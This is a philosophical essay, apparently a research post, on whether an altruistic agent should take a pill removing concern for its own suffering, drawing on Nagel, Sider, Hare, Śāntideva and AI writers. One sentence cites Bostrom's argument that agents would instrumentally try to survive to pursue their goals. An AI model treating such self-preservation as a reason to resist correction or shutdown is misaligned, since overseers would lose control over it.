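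The pill would count as a cure under Michael Brady's strict definition of suffering, but that probably wouldn't reassure an agent deciding whether to take it. The agent presumably wants a future burn to feel less horrible, and the pill won't change how the burn feels, even if the feeling no longer counts as suffering.

*Concern that is given no weight in decisions* leaves the agent just as unprotected and still longing for relief that it won't seek. If the longing is unpleasant, this is the worst of the four for the agent. Its one advantage is that other people might notice how much the agent wants relief and bring it a painkiller.

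Self-concern alone would therefore lead the agent to refuse the pill in the running case. Its overall decision depends on how much the pill would help others and how heavily the agent weighs its own suffering.

### A numerical example

Suppose that over some period the unchanged agent would suffer 10 units and relieve 40 units of suffering in others. If it took the pill, it would suffer 14 and relieve 50. It would suffer more because it would no longer rest when sore or go to the dentist for its own sake, but it would use the time and money saved to help other people. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the tradeoff between 4 more units of suffering for the agent and 10 more units of relief for others.

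In the sum w × S + O, which the agent tries to keep as small as possible, the pill raises S by 4 and lowers O by 10. The earlier agent should therefore accept if

4 × w < 10,

which means that w is below 2.5. An agent that counts its own suffering the same as anyone else's would take the pill. One that counts its own suffering three times as heavily would refuse.

Now suppose the pill also weakens the agent's ability or motivation to help, so the agent relieves less than 50. The table shows how the pill changes the total each agent is trying to minimise, so a negative number is an improvement.

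| Relief given after the pill | Cut from 50 | Earlier agent (w = 1) | Altered agent (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | none | −6 | −10 |
| 44 | 12% | 0 | −4 |
| 42 | 16% | +2 | −2 |
| 40 | 20% | +4 | 0 |

With w at 1, the earlier agent refuses the change if the cut is more than 12%, and the altered agent approves of it if the cut is less than 20%. At a cut of 16% they disagree, though they may agree on every fact about what the pill does. The altered agent approves because it relieves 2 more units than it used to, but the earlier agent refuses because the change also means 4 more units of its own suffering.

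When w is 1, the earlier agent minimises total suffering, including its own. So at a cut of 16%, the pill increases the total suffering in the world, yet the altered agent still favours it. That counts against relying on the altered agent's approval.

Uncertainty has the same effect as a cut. If the pill has a 12% chance of destroying the agent's concern for others, so that the agent relieves nobody, the expected relief is again 44. An agent with w at 1 should refuse the pill if the risk is any higher. Most people would want to know a lot about a pill that rewrites their motives before judging the risk to be below 12%.

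If the earlier agent accepts the pill, it is puzzling that it needs one. An agent that counts its own suffering equally with everyone else's should already be suffering 14 and relieving 50, because it thinks the extra 10 units of relief are worth 4 more units of its own suffering. Miller and colleagues solve this puzzle by pointing to other people's reactions, but nobody is watching here. The most likely explanation is that the agent doesn't manage to act on its own weights. For example, it means to stay at the hospital until midnight but goes home at ten with a headache. An agent with perfect self-control would gain nothing of this kind from the pill, so the pill's appeal depends on a weakness that practice or a good night's sleep might also remedy.

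### Does willingness to change show what matters?

Gandhi wouldn't edit away his concern about killing, and killing matters. *Self-modification, morality, and drugs* suggests from this that a person's willingness to edit away a concern may be a good guide to whether its object is morally significant. If so, and if an agent would happily edit away its concern about its own suffering, that suffering might not matter very much.

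The post's main analogy is with pollen allergies. People with hay fever have to care about pollen, but they would gladly take a drug that stopped them caring. They wouldn't shut down their whole immune system, because it also protects them from real infections. Similarly, the author works on a team that maintains computer systems. They adjust their monitoring software so that it doesn't wake them at night for nothing, but they wouldn't turn it off, because they want to know when a server is down. Moral feelings can also give false alarms, as when someone feels guilty about something she thinks, on reflection, is harmless. The author proposes that deciding something is morally significant means deciding that one wouldn't change oneself to stop noticing it.

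One commenter replied that this is a useful test but not reliable enough to serve as a definition. Another argued that an allergy drug doesn't alter the patient's values, since she still wants not to sneeze after taking it. The drug changes part of the world, her own body, to suit her preferences, whereas Gandhi's pill would change his preferences.

This objection matters a great deal for the altered agent. An allergy drug is like a pill that removes pain or its unpleasantness. People take painkillers because pain is bad, so their eagerness to take them hardly shows that pain is insignificant. The pill in the running case is more like an allergy drug that leaves the patient sneezing, wheezing and miserable, and removes only her wish to breathe freely. It's hard to imagine anyone buying such a drug.

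The test also goes wrong when the stakes are high, as a further comment points out, because *not* changing oneself can have extremely bad consequences. In the numerical example, an agent with w at 1 counts its own suffering as fully as a stranger's, but it still takes the pill because 10 is more than 4. Its suffering matters to it but is outweighed. Avoiding this problem would require asking whether the agent would give up the concern if nothing else were at stake. But then any agent with w above zero would refuse, while an altered agent would do nothing to get its concern back. The same burn would be significant by one agent's answer and insignificant by the other's.

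The test, then, detects what an agent already cares about. A cruel man might be glad to lose his last twinges of pity, but his victims would matter as much as before. One commenter made the related point that people naturally want whatever they regard as good to stay good, but that this doesn't determine what makes it good.

The post's author later added that he had mainly been thinking of the more modest goal of training quick reactions to fit considered judgments. An agent that had already concluded, on other grounds, that its own suffering didn't matter could treat self-concern as a false alarm and try to silence it. Even then it might be wise to wait. Another commenter, discussing whether a new vegetarian should get rid of her desire for steak, asked what happens if she changes her mind. An agent that has removed every feeling that conflicts with its theory has fewer ways to find out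 that the theory is wrong.

### What an altruist needs self-concern for

Even an agent that thought its own suffering unimportant would have some practical reason to care about it. A badly infected hand would stop it from driving a neighbour to hospital. Bostrom argues that agents that don't value their own survival for its own sake would still, in a wide range of conditions, try to survive in order to achieve their other goals. An agent made indifferent to its suffering can likewise look after itself in order to help others. It would treat the infection, eat properly and get enough sleep to be useful the next day.

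*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* suggests that this could work well for a machine. In Yudkowsky's account, pain in humans discourages whatever led to the injury, signals damage, and pulls attention away from other things until the person responds. An AI that broke a toe while crossing a room could achieve the same results by reasoning. It could work out that more stress on the fracture would stop it from crossing other rooms, and so walk carefully and arrange a repair. It could also identify which of its habits had distracted it and adjust them.

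The AI that Yudkowsky describes cares about the people around it but has nothing at the centre of its values corresponding to "me". A young AI of this kind wouldn't understand a question about its own welfare. Yudkowsky explicitly distinguishes it from a human who has set the value of her own welfare to zero. His AI never had an observer-centred goal system, which he thinks evolution added to human minds, whereas the altered agent started with one and has had part of it removed. In humans, Yudkowsky says, general intelligence sits on top of older systems that evolved to work without it, and connects to them only crudely. So reasoning might serve the functions of pain perfectly well in a mind designed for the purpose, but much less well in a person who had taken a pill.

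Some theorists doubt that even a machine could do without suffering. Agarwal and Edelman (2020), in *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, quote Metzinger's claim that suffering is necessary for autonomous self-motivation and truly intelligent behaviour. They also cite evolutionary simulations in which a mix of positive and negative states, following successes and failures, motivated agents better than positive states alone. They still hope to build conscious machines that don't suffer. They think a machine with no preferences about its experiences wouldn't work, because it has to prefer achieving its goals to failing. Instead, they propose training the machine to identify with awareness in general rather than with the self that has the bad experiences, somewhat as advanced meditators report doing. The machine would still have negative states and avoid them automatically,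 but there would be no one to suffer from them.

The idea that unpleasant states stop being suffering when their owner stops identifying with them is a hypothesis that nobody has to accept, but it suggests where the pill is most dangerous to an altruist. The machine that Agarwal and Edelman want would still avoid damage automatically. The altered agent keeps only reflexes such as wincing and has to reason its way to everything else. It has to notice that its back is getting worse, estimate when this will start to interfere with lifting patients, and decide that seeing a doctor is worth taking an afternoon away from other people. An agent that cares about its own suffering does most of this automatically. An agent that makes the calculation too late, or never finds time for it, could easily lose more than the 12% of its helpfulness that the numerical example allows.

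Self-concern can also get in the way. Fear of a needle stops some people giving blood, and a person with chronic pain may spend hours worrying about pain that no longer indicates damage. The system administrator's policy of fixing the false alarms and leaving the monitoring on seems sensible here. If psychologists found that dulling people's pain also made them help less, an altruist would have a further reason to be careful.

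Purely instrumental care also lasts only as long as the agent is useful, and better reasoning wouldn't fix that. Suppose the altered agent is dying and can't do anything more for anyone. It no longer has a reason to look after its body, and unless its distress upsets other people, it has no motive to ask for morphine. Before taking the pill, the agent should count those last weeks when it estimates how much the pill would add to its suffering.

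### One small pill at a time

An agent that would refuse to lose all its self-concern might agree to lose a little. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, another LessWrong post, tells a version of Gandhi's story in which someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He would still be a pacifist in practice, and he could save lives with the money, so he accepts. He might decide in advance to stop after five pills. But the man who decides about the sixth pill is only 95% Gandhi, who cares a bit less about pacifism and doesn't see why he shouldn't go down to 90%. If each version of him is willing to become 5% more murderous, he eventually ends up killing people in the streets of Delhi.

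The same thing can happen to self-concern. Suppose the agent starts with w at 1 and each pill lowers it by 0.2. Each pill makes the agent take less care of itself, which adds 5 units to its suffering. In return, the person offering the pills makes a donation that relieves other people's suffering by 6 units for the first pill, 5 for the second, and one unit less for each pill after that.

| Pill | w when deciding | Others' relief | Own suffering × w | Gain by current w | Running total by original w |
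|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 6 | 5 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 4 | 3 | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 2 | +1 | −2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | +1 | −5 |

At every step the agent gains 1, measured by its w at that step. By the end, it has added 25 units to its own suffering and relieved 20 units in others. The agent that took the first pill would have refused that deal if someone had offered it all at once. None of the agents along the way miscalculated, but each used a slightly different w from the one before.

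Looking ahead can help. After the first pill, an agent that expected to take the other four would compare 14 units of relief with 16 units of weighted suffering, and would stop. But people often don't look ahead, and they can slide like this without any pills. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes someone who wants to be in bed by midnight but is playing a computer game. At midnight he allows himself ten more minutes, does so again at ten past, and is still playing at sunrise. A carer who skips one break and then gets used to skipping them may be in a similar position.

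The post recommends choosing a stopping point in advance and setting a penalty for crossing it. The point can be arbitrary as long as it stands out, which makes it a *Schelling point*. For example, Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend and ask the friend to destroy them if he takes more than five pills.

This works if the agent knows that more pills are coming. Miller and colleagues describe a case in which the agent doesn't know. A paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance and make it binding by both changing their values to give each product half the weight. Then they unexpectedly meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because, under their mixed values, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than all the paperclips they would lose. After two voluntary changes, the former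 paperclip maker hates paperclips.

To prevent this, Miller and colleagues suggest adding a condition to the first change that the agent will never again change its values in a way that is worse by the standards of its original values. But allies may not trust a partner who stays loyal to its old values in this way, since a later change might erase the values it has come to share with them.

Under such a condition, the agent with the pills would use its original w of 1 whenever it decides about another pill, and its lower w for everything else. It would take the first pill, have no preference about the second and refuse the third. It might find this rule irritating, because by then it would sincerely believe that its old self had cared too much about pain. If it has left the remaining pills with a friend, the friend should expect it to ask for them and to argue well for getting them back.

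## Can suffering matter in others if it does not matter in oneself?

Imagine the altered agent is a nurse on a burns ward and has a badly burnt hand. It hurries to fetch morphine for a patient but takes none itself, although there is plenty. If the patient asked why it went to so much trouble for him, it would probably answer that burns are terrible. He might then ask why it took nothing for its own burn.

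The best-known argument that any answer about whether suffering matters must apply both to oneself and to others comes from Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Nagel aimed it at egoists, who think their own pain gives them reasons to act but other people's pain doesn't. In *The Reasons We Can Share*, Korsgaard (1993) explains the central idea with the familiar question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?"

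Suppose a man who is tormenting a stranger is asked to imagine a stranger tormenting him. Nagel thinks he would resent this as well as dislike it, and resenting it involves thinking that his imagined tormentor has a reason to stop. That reason is that he doesn't like being tormented. But to the imagined tormentor, he is just some person or other. So he already believes that anyone's pain gives other people a reason to stop it, and he can't then deny that the pain of the stranger he is tormenting gives him one.

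An *agent-neutral reason* to relieve suffering holds for everyone, no matter who is suffering. "Everyone has a reason to relieve her own pain" describes agent-relative reasons, because it gives each person a different aim, while "Everyone has a reason to relieve anyone's pain" gives everybody the same aim. Nagel thought that people have to accept the second statement if they see themselves as one person among others who are equally real. Thomas, in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, describes Nagel's view that an egoist who refuses to accept it implicitly treats himself as the only conscious being in the world.

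Nagel later decided that many reasons aren't agent-neutral. Someone who longs to climb Kilimanjaro has a reason to climb it, but other people may have no reason to help. He didn't change his mind about pain. In his 1979 lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity*, he argues that wanting pain to stop isn't a personal project like mountaineering, since the desire arises in whoever feels the pain. If pain gave people only agent-relative reasons, he would have a reason to take an aspirin for his headache, but there would be no reason for him to have the aspirin, which he finds very peculiar. He also imagines a patient on a burns ward who understands why his own pain is a reason to want a painkiller, but not how his neighbour's groans could be a reason to want one for the neighbour. Nagel replies that the neighbour's pain is just as awful.

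This argument is limited as a proof, because an egoist could want his tormentor to stop without thinking that the tormentor has any reason to. Nagel admits that he finds the badness of pain self-evident, which makes it hard to support with anything more certain, and he calls the egoist unreasonable but not inconsistent. Rachels (2002) examined several arguments of this kind and concluded that all but one fail completely. But the altered agent already accepts that other people's pain gives it reasons, so we only have to show it that its own pain does too.

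### Egoism in reverse

If anyone's pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, the agent's pain gives the agent a reason too. According to a chapter titled *Nagel's Internalism*, Nagel holds that a genuine value gives everyone a reason to promote it both for one another and for themselves. In *Egoism and altruism*, Kraut (1998) objects to egoism on the grounds that no fact about oneself justifies leaving others out of one's ultimate aims. This objection seems to apply equally to leaving oneself out.

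Suppose the nurse reads on a chart that someone on the ward has gone six hours with a serious burn and no pain relief. Indignant, it goes to get morphine, but puts the morphine back when it notices its own name at the top of the chart. An egoist would do the reverse, ignoring the chart until he saw that it was his. Both base their decision on the name, although it adds nothing to the description of the burn.

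The nurse can reply that its patients want their pain to stop, while it doesn't want its own pain to stop. Whether this difference matters depends on what makes pain bad.

Korsgaard distinguishes two ways to understand agent-neutral values. Under what she calls Objective Realism, these values exist for everyone, whether or not anybody cares about them. Under what she calls Intersubjectivism, values begin as somebody's own and become shared when people take up each other's aims. On this second view, suffering is bad for everyone because it is bad for the sufferer. She thinks Nagel wavers between the two, though his claim that suffering is bad "period, and not just for the sufferer" fits Objective Realism.

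For a realist, the nurse's wishes don't determine whether pain is bad. Nagel (1986), in *The View from Nowhere*, describes the right attitude to a pain as "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it." He also thinks that people want pain to go away because it is bad, and that their wanting this isn't what makes it bad. If so, losing that desire by taking a pill is no evidence that the pain isn't bad.

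Intersubjectivism makes the nurse's indifference to its own burn easier to defend. If shared reasons have to begin with something the sufferer cares about, an agent that doesn't care about its burn may have no reason for relief that others could share. But then it has to treat other people the same way. Suppose a colleague who took the same pill is in the next bed with the same burn. If the nurse gives him morphine, it can't justify neglecting itself by saying that it doesn't want relief, because he doesn't either. If it leaves him to suffer, it is consistent, but its concern for others is only concern for what they want.

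An intersubjectivist could also hold that pain is bad for someone who doesn't want to be rid of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Altruism* considers a person who denies that physical suffering is bad for him, as the Stoics thought he should. It concludes that he is wrong on any plausible theory of well-being, and that someone who relieves his pain out of concern for his well-being still acts altruistically. This seems right about the nurse too, because it dislikes its burn and the burn feels horrible.

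### Taking on ten to spare one

Ordinary morality, however, doesn't treat self and others alike, which may support the view that the altered agent could still be a good moral agent. Slote (1984) points out in *Morality and self-other asymmetry* that a person who doesn't bother to avoid a pain, when nobody else is affected, may be irrational or stupid but isn't doing anything morally wrong. Letting someone else suffer the same pain for no reason does seem wrong. Philosophers call this difference the *self-other asymmetry*. Michael Stocker had drawn attention to similar cases in 1976.

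Sider (1993), in *Asymmetry and Self-Sacrifice*, illustrates the asymmetry with two cases. In the first, Gallant would get 5 units of pleasure from going to the movies, but he stays at home. In the second, Gallant would love to go, but Goofus has a ticket that only Gallant can use and spitefully rips it up. Gallant loses the same 5 units each time, but only Goofus has done wrong. To check that this isn't because Gallant didn't feel like going in the first case, Sider changes it so that Gallant really wants to see the film and stays at home anyway. This is odd, but still not immoral.

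The asymmetry is most striking when someone accepts greater suffering to spare another person a smaller amount. Suppose a ward has one dose of painkiller left. Without the dose, the nurse will suffer 10 units while a doctor cleans its burn. The nurse gives the dose to another patient, whose mild headache causes 1 unit of suffering.

Suppose a trade raises the agent's own suffering, S, by 10 and lowers the suffering of others, O, by 1. If the agent weighs both equally, w is 1 and the total in the formula w × S + O rises by 9. An agent would make this trade only if w were below 0.1, meaning that it counted its own suffering at less than a tenth of anyone else's. The altered agent, whose w is zero, would make the trade even if its own suffering rose by 1,000.

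Most people would probably call the nurse silly, but they wouldn't accuse it of wronging anyone. Sider tries to build this judgment into utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most good. He starts with a theory on which an act is right if it is best for everyone other than the person doing it. The altered agent already chooses this way. Sider rejects the theory as an account of duty because it would require him to go through 20 units of pain to spare someone an inconvenience worth 1. He thinks that choice would be permissible, though foolish.

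Under his replacement, one option beats another only if it is better both in total and for everybody other than the agent. An act is right as long as no alternative beats it. Keeping the dose is better in total and giving it away is better for others, so neither beats the other and the nurse may do either.

Under Sider's rule, nothing the altered agent does is wrong, because it always does what is best for others and so no alternative can be better for them. Splawn (2001), in *The Self-other Asymmetry and Act-utilitarianism*, argues that the rule fails, and that no theory that is still recognisably act-utilitarian could incorporate the asymmetry. Ashford (2001), in *A Response to Splawn*, defends the rule as a way to make people maximise all welfare except their own, but agrees that it misses some common-sense intuitions. The rule does seem too permissive in one way. If the patient had brought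 his own headache tablets, the nurse could take them without asking, because its burn is worse than his headache and the theft would be better in total.

A permission that is harmless when one person uses it can also work badly when everyone uses it fully. Suppose two altered agents are each about to suffer 1 unit, which the other can prevent by taking on 10. Each cares only about the other's suffering, so both do it and end up suffering 10 units instead of 1. This is a bad result even by their own standards, since the person each was trying to help now suffers ten times as much. Two egoists would have left each other alone and suffered 1 unit each. The altered agents could avoid this by agreeing not to help each other, which each would want for the other's sake.

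Korsgaard would object to some of this arithmetic. On the intersubjective view, everything good or bad is good or bad for someone. The sum of the nurse's suffering and the patient's isn't bad for anyone, so there is no further bad thing of size 9. But we can see that the trade is a poor one without adding, because one person suffers a great deal of pain to spare another very little. If the nurse watched two strangers making that exchange, it would try to talk the first one out of it.

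### A gift and a thing of no value

The asymmetry permits people to accept a loss, but gives them no reason to think that they lose nothing. A woman who forgives her brother a £1,000 debt may know exactly what she could have done with the money. Sider says that an agent may ignore his own well-being but doesn't have to, and Sider's rule still includes the agent's suffering in the total. If it didn't, the nurse would have no right to keep the painkiller.

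So the altered agent can use the asymmetry to defend its actions, but not its belief that its suffering has no value. That belief would also make it misunderstand its own generosity. The encyclopedia's entry on altruism describes a man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket and phones the box office so that someone else can have it. He acts purely for another person's benefit but sacrifices nothing. The nurse gives up relief from 10 units of suffering. If it thinks its suffering is worthless, it will think that it, like the man with the ticket, has sacrificed nothing.

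The standard explanation of why morality doesn't demand heroic sacrifices is that each person is allowed to treat themselves as if they were uniquely important. *What We Owe to Ourselves* (Muñoz 2019) argues that this can't be reconciled with the view that morality is impartial and everyone is equal. An agent that regards itself as uniquely unimportant doesn't fit that view any better.

But the altered agent doesn't have to hold this belief. The pill removed a motive, and someone can judge that a thing is bad without being moved to act. Many people agree that they should see a dentist but never make an appointment. The nurse might look at its hand and sincerely think that its suffering is bad and that it would be better if the suffering stopped.

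The difference would show if a colleague noticed the burn and brought the nurse morphine. A nurse that judged its suffering bad would take the morphine and agree that the colleague had done some good, though it would not have fetched any for itself. A nurse that believed its suffering did not matter would tell the colleague that she was wasting her time.

Nagel would also have objected to the first nurse. In *The Possibility of Altruism*, he held that judging that one has a reason to do something brings some motivation to do it, whether one thinks of oneself as "I" or as one person among many. The nurse agrees that the person with the burnt hand should have morphine and knows that it is itself that person, yet it isn't moved. Nagel would say it has failed to unite its personal and impersonal views of itself. Parfit's agony argument doesn't rely on such a close link between reasons and motives,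 but he would still think the nurse was ignoring a reason.

These criticisms are real, but milder than those of an agent that falsely believes its own pain doesn't matter. A nurse that judges its own pain bad can explain why pain matters in the same way for its patients and for itself. It has a gap in its motivation, but it can describe that gap accurately. A nurse that thinks its own pain doesn't matter has to explain why the same sensation, disliked just as much, is terrible for a patient but not bad at all for the nurse.

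### "How would you like it?"

The Golden Rule, as given in Luke's gospel, is to treat others as you would want them to treat you. It would be a poor guide for the altered nurse, which wouldn't mind if someone left its own burns untreated. Taken literally, the rule would permit it to leave its patients' burns untreated too. Nagel's question about the tormented stranger has the same weakness. If asked how it would like such treatment, the nurse could truthfully say that it wouldn't care, and it wouldn't feel the resentment that Nagel's argument relies on.

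The philosopher R. M. Hare tried to turn the Golden Rule into a rigorous form of argument. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* presents it, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If B says that he *ought* to imprison A, rather than just deciding to do it, he commits himself to a principle that covers everyone in the same position. He then has to accept that C should imprison him too, which he is unlikely to want. The argument is supposed to work even if B has no debts, because the principle still implies that someone should imprison B if he is ever in A's situation.

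If B is an altered agent, it might object to prison because it could help fewer people from a cell, but the misery of being there wouldn't bother it. If prison involved only misery, B could willingly agree that C should lock it up, and the argument would give B no reason to spare A.

The mistake is in the description of A's situation. If it includes only the cell, B can accept being in it, but A's situation also includes his dread of the cell. Under the repaired rule, B considers what it would want done if it were in A's place *with A's preferences*, and it would desperately want to stay out of prison. Hare adopted a version of this rule in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He thought that to imagine being another person, one has to give that person's preferences the weight they would have if they were one's own. By this rule, the nurse should bring its patients morphine, however little it would want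 any itself.

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare allowed that a fanatic could escape the argument. A man who passionately believes that debtors deserve a hard time might sincerely want to go to prison if he ever fell into debt. Hare later tried to deal with him by treating ideals as preferences, weighted only by how strongly people hold them and how many people share them. The fanatic then has to weigh his ideal against the wishes of all the debtors who want to stay out of prison, including the wishes he would have in their place. Someone might want debtors punished so much that he would rather go to prison than see them treated leniently, but Hare thought this improbable. He thought a fanatic was more likely failing to give due weight to interests he has or would have, which is a kind of imprudence.

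Like the fanatic, the altered agent disregards its own interests, but it isn't a fanatic because it has no ideal that it wants other people to suffer for. It could become one if it started to think that everyone ought to rise above pain as it has, and began to ration patients' morphine. Hare's reply would then apply, because the agent's wish for tougher patients is only one preference, and the preferences of people with burns are much stronger.

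The repaired rule protects the patients but does little for the nurse. If what counts is what people want, the nurse has no wish for relief to count when its hand hurts, unless disliking the pain is itself a wish. Other people's wishes for the nurse might count, for example if its children want its hand to stop hurting. The encyclopedia's entry on Hare notes that he left some of this open, including whether to count preferences about things that may never affect the experience of the person who has them.

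It is also unclear how the rule could persuade such an agent. The entry describes Hare's method as producing a "universalized prudence", in which each person extends to everyone the care she would take of herself in their place. The altered agent takes no such care. If it thinks "suppose I were that patient" and keeps its present attitude to its own suffering, it will conclude that the suffering wouldn't matter. Hare's answer is that the word "I" already commits the speaker to giving some weight to what the imagined person wants. This is a strong claim to rest on one word, and the entry is sceptical of it. It suggests that Hare could have settled for imagining *being* Napoleon, or what it was like to be him, instead of imagining that *I am* Napoleon. The nurse can do this easily, since it knows how a burn feels and can see how badly the patient wants relief. But then it is just paying attention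 to the patient, and its own place in the thought experiment makes no difference.

### Suffering without an owner

A much older argument is meant to remove the "I" altogether. It appears in the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a guide for people committed to seeking awakening for the benefit of all beings. The guide is traditionally attributed to Śāntideva, an eighth-century monk at Nālandā in India. Priest, Garfield and Jenkins (2014) report in *The Śāntideva Passage* that a later editor probably wrote the verses about ownerless suffering.

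Verses 101 to 103 of the eighth chapter can be read as an argument with four steps:

1. A person is a series of events and a collection of parts. Like an army, it isn't a real thing over and above its members.
2. So no one exists for suffering to belong to.
3. If suffering has no owner, there is no real difference between "my" suffering and "yours".
4. Everyone agrees that suffering should be relieved. If any of it should be, all of it should be.

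The argument builds on a question in an earlier verse: why do people who ignore a stranger's suffering because it doesn't hurt them still try to prevent suffering in their own future bodies, which doesn't hurt them now either?

On one traditional interpretation, the argument relies on Abhidharma, a Buddhist theory that wholes such as persons and armies exist only by convention, while momentary events such as pains are ultimately real. This explains how there can be suffering without sufferers. But Śāntideva belonged to the Madhyamaka school, which holds that nothing is ultimately real. As Priest and colleagues point out, if we could disregard persons because they are merely conventional, we could disregard suffering for the same reason. They add that Buddhist scholars disagree about how strong this objection is.

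Paul Williams, a scholar of Buddhism, made the most famous criticism of Śāntideva's argument. Harris (2011) explains the criticism in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?* (*anātman* is the doctrine that there is no self). To put himself ahead of another man, Archibald, Williams only needs to be able to tell the two of them apart, and the everyday distinction between persons is enough for that. To rule out selfishness, Śāntideva would have to deny that persons exist even in the everyday sense. But then there would be nobody to help or be helped, which would destroy the way of life he recommends.

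Wetlesen (2002), in *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?*, notes that Williams concedes that accepting persons as a conventional truth would be a way out, but seems to assume that these persons would have to be separate individuals. According to Harris, Wetlesen suggests that Śāntideva had in mind a wider self that includes other people. Śāntideva's text does compare the world to a body whose hand protects its foot. In that comparison, an agent that stopped caring about its own suffering would be like a hand that looks after every part of the body except itself.

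Harris thinks Williams is uncharitable, because the book constantly addresses ordinary people and tells them what to do. He prefers to read the verses as an argument against discrimination. On this reading, anyone who favours her own future self over other people needs to cite a relevant difference, and a merely conventional identity with that future self isn't one. But he thinks the argument leads either to a moderate egoism or to apathy. If the conventional ties between a person now and herself next year are important enough to give her a reason to care about her future, they also give her a reason to put herself first. If they aren't, she may have no reason to care about anyone's future, including her own.

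Mark Siderits tries to avoid the problem by insisting that pain is bad whether or not anyone owns it. Harris replies that people's agreement that pain is bad may depend on their belief in lasting persons, a belief Śāntideva wants to remove. Harris imagines a world where suffering occurs only in isolated flashes, unconnected to any other mental events, and finds he has no intuition about whether anyone ought to prevent it. His uncertainty is easy to share, but some people would surely want to stop the flashes if each were as bad as the worst moment of a burn.

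Even if the argument works, it doesn't support the altered agent. If all suffering should be relieved just because it is suffering, that includes the agent's own, and w is 1. Prajñākaramati, who wrote an influential Indian commentary on the text, treats the conclusion that one should not help oneself as an absurdity that a sound argument has to avoid. Siderits's version adds a practical reason for people to start with themselves, since nobody is better placed to prevent a person's gum disease than that person. If the argument instead collapses into apathy, the agent has no reason to relieve anyone's suffering, so O is lost along with S. No version of the argument keeps O and removes only S, because the agent would have to pick out some suffering as *its own* and ignore it for that reason, and under the argument no such distinction exists.

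Harris suspects that the verses, which come from a chapter on meditation, may be an exercise rather than an argument. He suggests that someone already committed to helping everyone could use them to reflect that selves aren't real when she feels attached to herself, then turn her attention back to the suffering of particular beings when she starts to feel apathetic. The exercise may push harder against self-concern than its goal requires, just as a man who always takes the biggest slice of cake might practise taking the smallest so that he learns to take a fair share.

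John Pettit, another of Williams's critics, thinks that the verses target the instinctive sense of "me" that arises when someone insults us, and that selfishness will disappear once that sense is gone. Harris agrees that losing it would remove the greatest obstacle to caring about others equally. But he points out that a person who has lost it, and regards herself and everyone else with perfect calm, could just as well do nothing for anybody. If the altered agent still fetches morphine for its patients, something other than its lack of self-concern must be motivating it.

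## What would move an agent without self-concern to help others?

The person offering the pill says that the agent will still care about others after taking it. How plausible this is depends on where such concern comes from. Aristotle, Rousseau and Adam Smith all thought that people feel for others partly because they can imagine or expect the same suffering themselves. If they were right, the pill may also weaken the agent's pity. Seneca and Kant thought that people can help without pity, so the agent might still fetch morphine for someone in pain even if it lost its pity.

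### Pity and the fear of the same thing

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle defines pity as a kind of pain that people feel when a serious evil befalls someone who doesn't deserve it, if they might expect the same sort of evil to befall themselves or a friend before long. So people who have lost everything won't feel pity, because they think nothing worse can happen to them. Nor will people who think themselves immensely fortunate, because they think their good fortune includes safety from misfortune. People who have suffered and come through it are more prone to pity, and so are people with parents, wives or children.

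The altered nurse meets much of this description. It has a burnt hand, and it knows it could be burnt again. But Aristotle adds, as a general principle, that people pity in others what they fear for themselves, and the nurse doesn't fear burns. If it still judges its own suffering to be bad, it can at least expect an evil without fearing it. If it believed its suffering didn't matter, it would be more like the immensely fortunate, who think no evil can befall them.

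The words "or a friend" allow for another way the nurse could feel pity. If it has a daughter, it still fears that she could be burned, so it can pity a stranger's child who is. But fear for a daughter is already concern for someone else, so this explains how concern might spread from loved ones to strangers, not how an agent with no concern for others would acquire it.

Aristotle also thought that fear for oneself can prevent pity, because panic-stricken people are absorbed in what is happening to them. In a hospital fire, the altered nurse wouldn't panic about being burnt and so might be one of the few people there still able to pity anyone.

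Rousseau built a theory of moral education on similar ideas. James (2024), in *Rousseau and Kant on the Moral Value of Compassion*, describes how the imaginary pupil in Rousseau's *Emile* starts out with only self-love, and loves his sister as he loves his watch. Pity is what first makes him care how other people's lives are going. Rousseau gives three maxims about it:

1. People put themselves in the place of those who are worse off, not those who are happier.
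2. They pity only misfortunes that they know they could suffer too.
3. How much they pity someone depends on how much they think that person feels, not on how bad the misfortune is.

Rousseau illustrates the second maxim by saying that kings have no pity for their subjects because they never expect to be ordinary men, and that the rich are hard on the poor because they don't fear becoming poor. He therefore wants the tutor to startle the pupil with the illnesses and disasters that could strike him at any time. He answers the complaint that this will make the boy timid by saying that making him kind comes first.

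These examples don't distinguish expecting a misfortune from fearing it. People who expect a misfortune usually fear it too, but the altered agent would expect it without fear, like a king who has good reason to think he'll be begging in the street by spring and doesn't mind. If expecting poverty makes a king kinder by showing him that beggars are people like himself, this king should pity them. If it works by frightening him, he won't. The maxim is also too strong, since a man can pity his wife in labour although he knows he will never give birth.

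In James's interpretation, knowledge matters more than fear. The pupil knows from his own life that unsatisfied desires hurt. When he sees someone suffering, he asks himself what she wanted, and so comes to see her as a person with aims of her own. Before taking the pill, the altered agent also learnt that unsatisfied desires hurt, and it has no reason to forget this. An agent that had never minded its own suffering might never have learnt it.

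In explaining his third maxim, Rousseau said he thought the rich console themselves for the harm they do to the poor by supposing that the poor are too stupid to feel it. An agent that feels pain without wanting relief could make a similar mistake by assuming that its patients are as untroubled by their pain as it is by its own.

### "Must always feel less"

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), starts from the fact that nobody can feel another person's sensations. When our brother is on the rack, we can only imagine what we would feel in his place, and this gives us a weaker version of the same feeling. Smith's evidence includes involuntary movements. People draw back their own leg when they see a blow about to land on someone else's, and a crowd watching a dancer on a slack rope twists and sways as he does.

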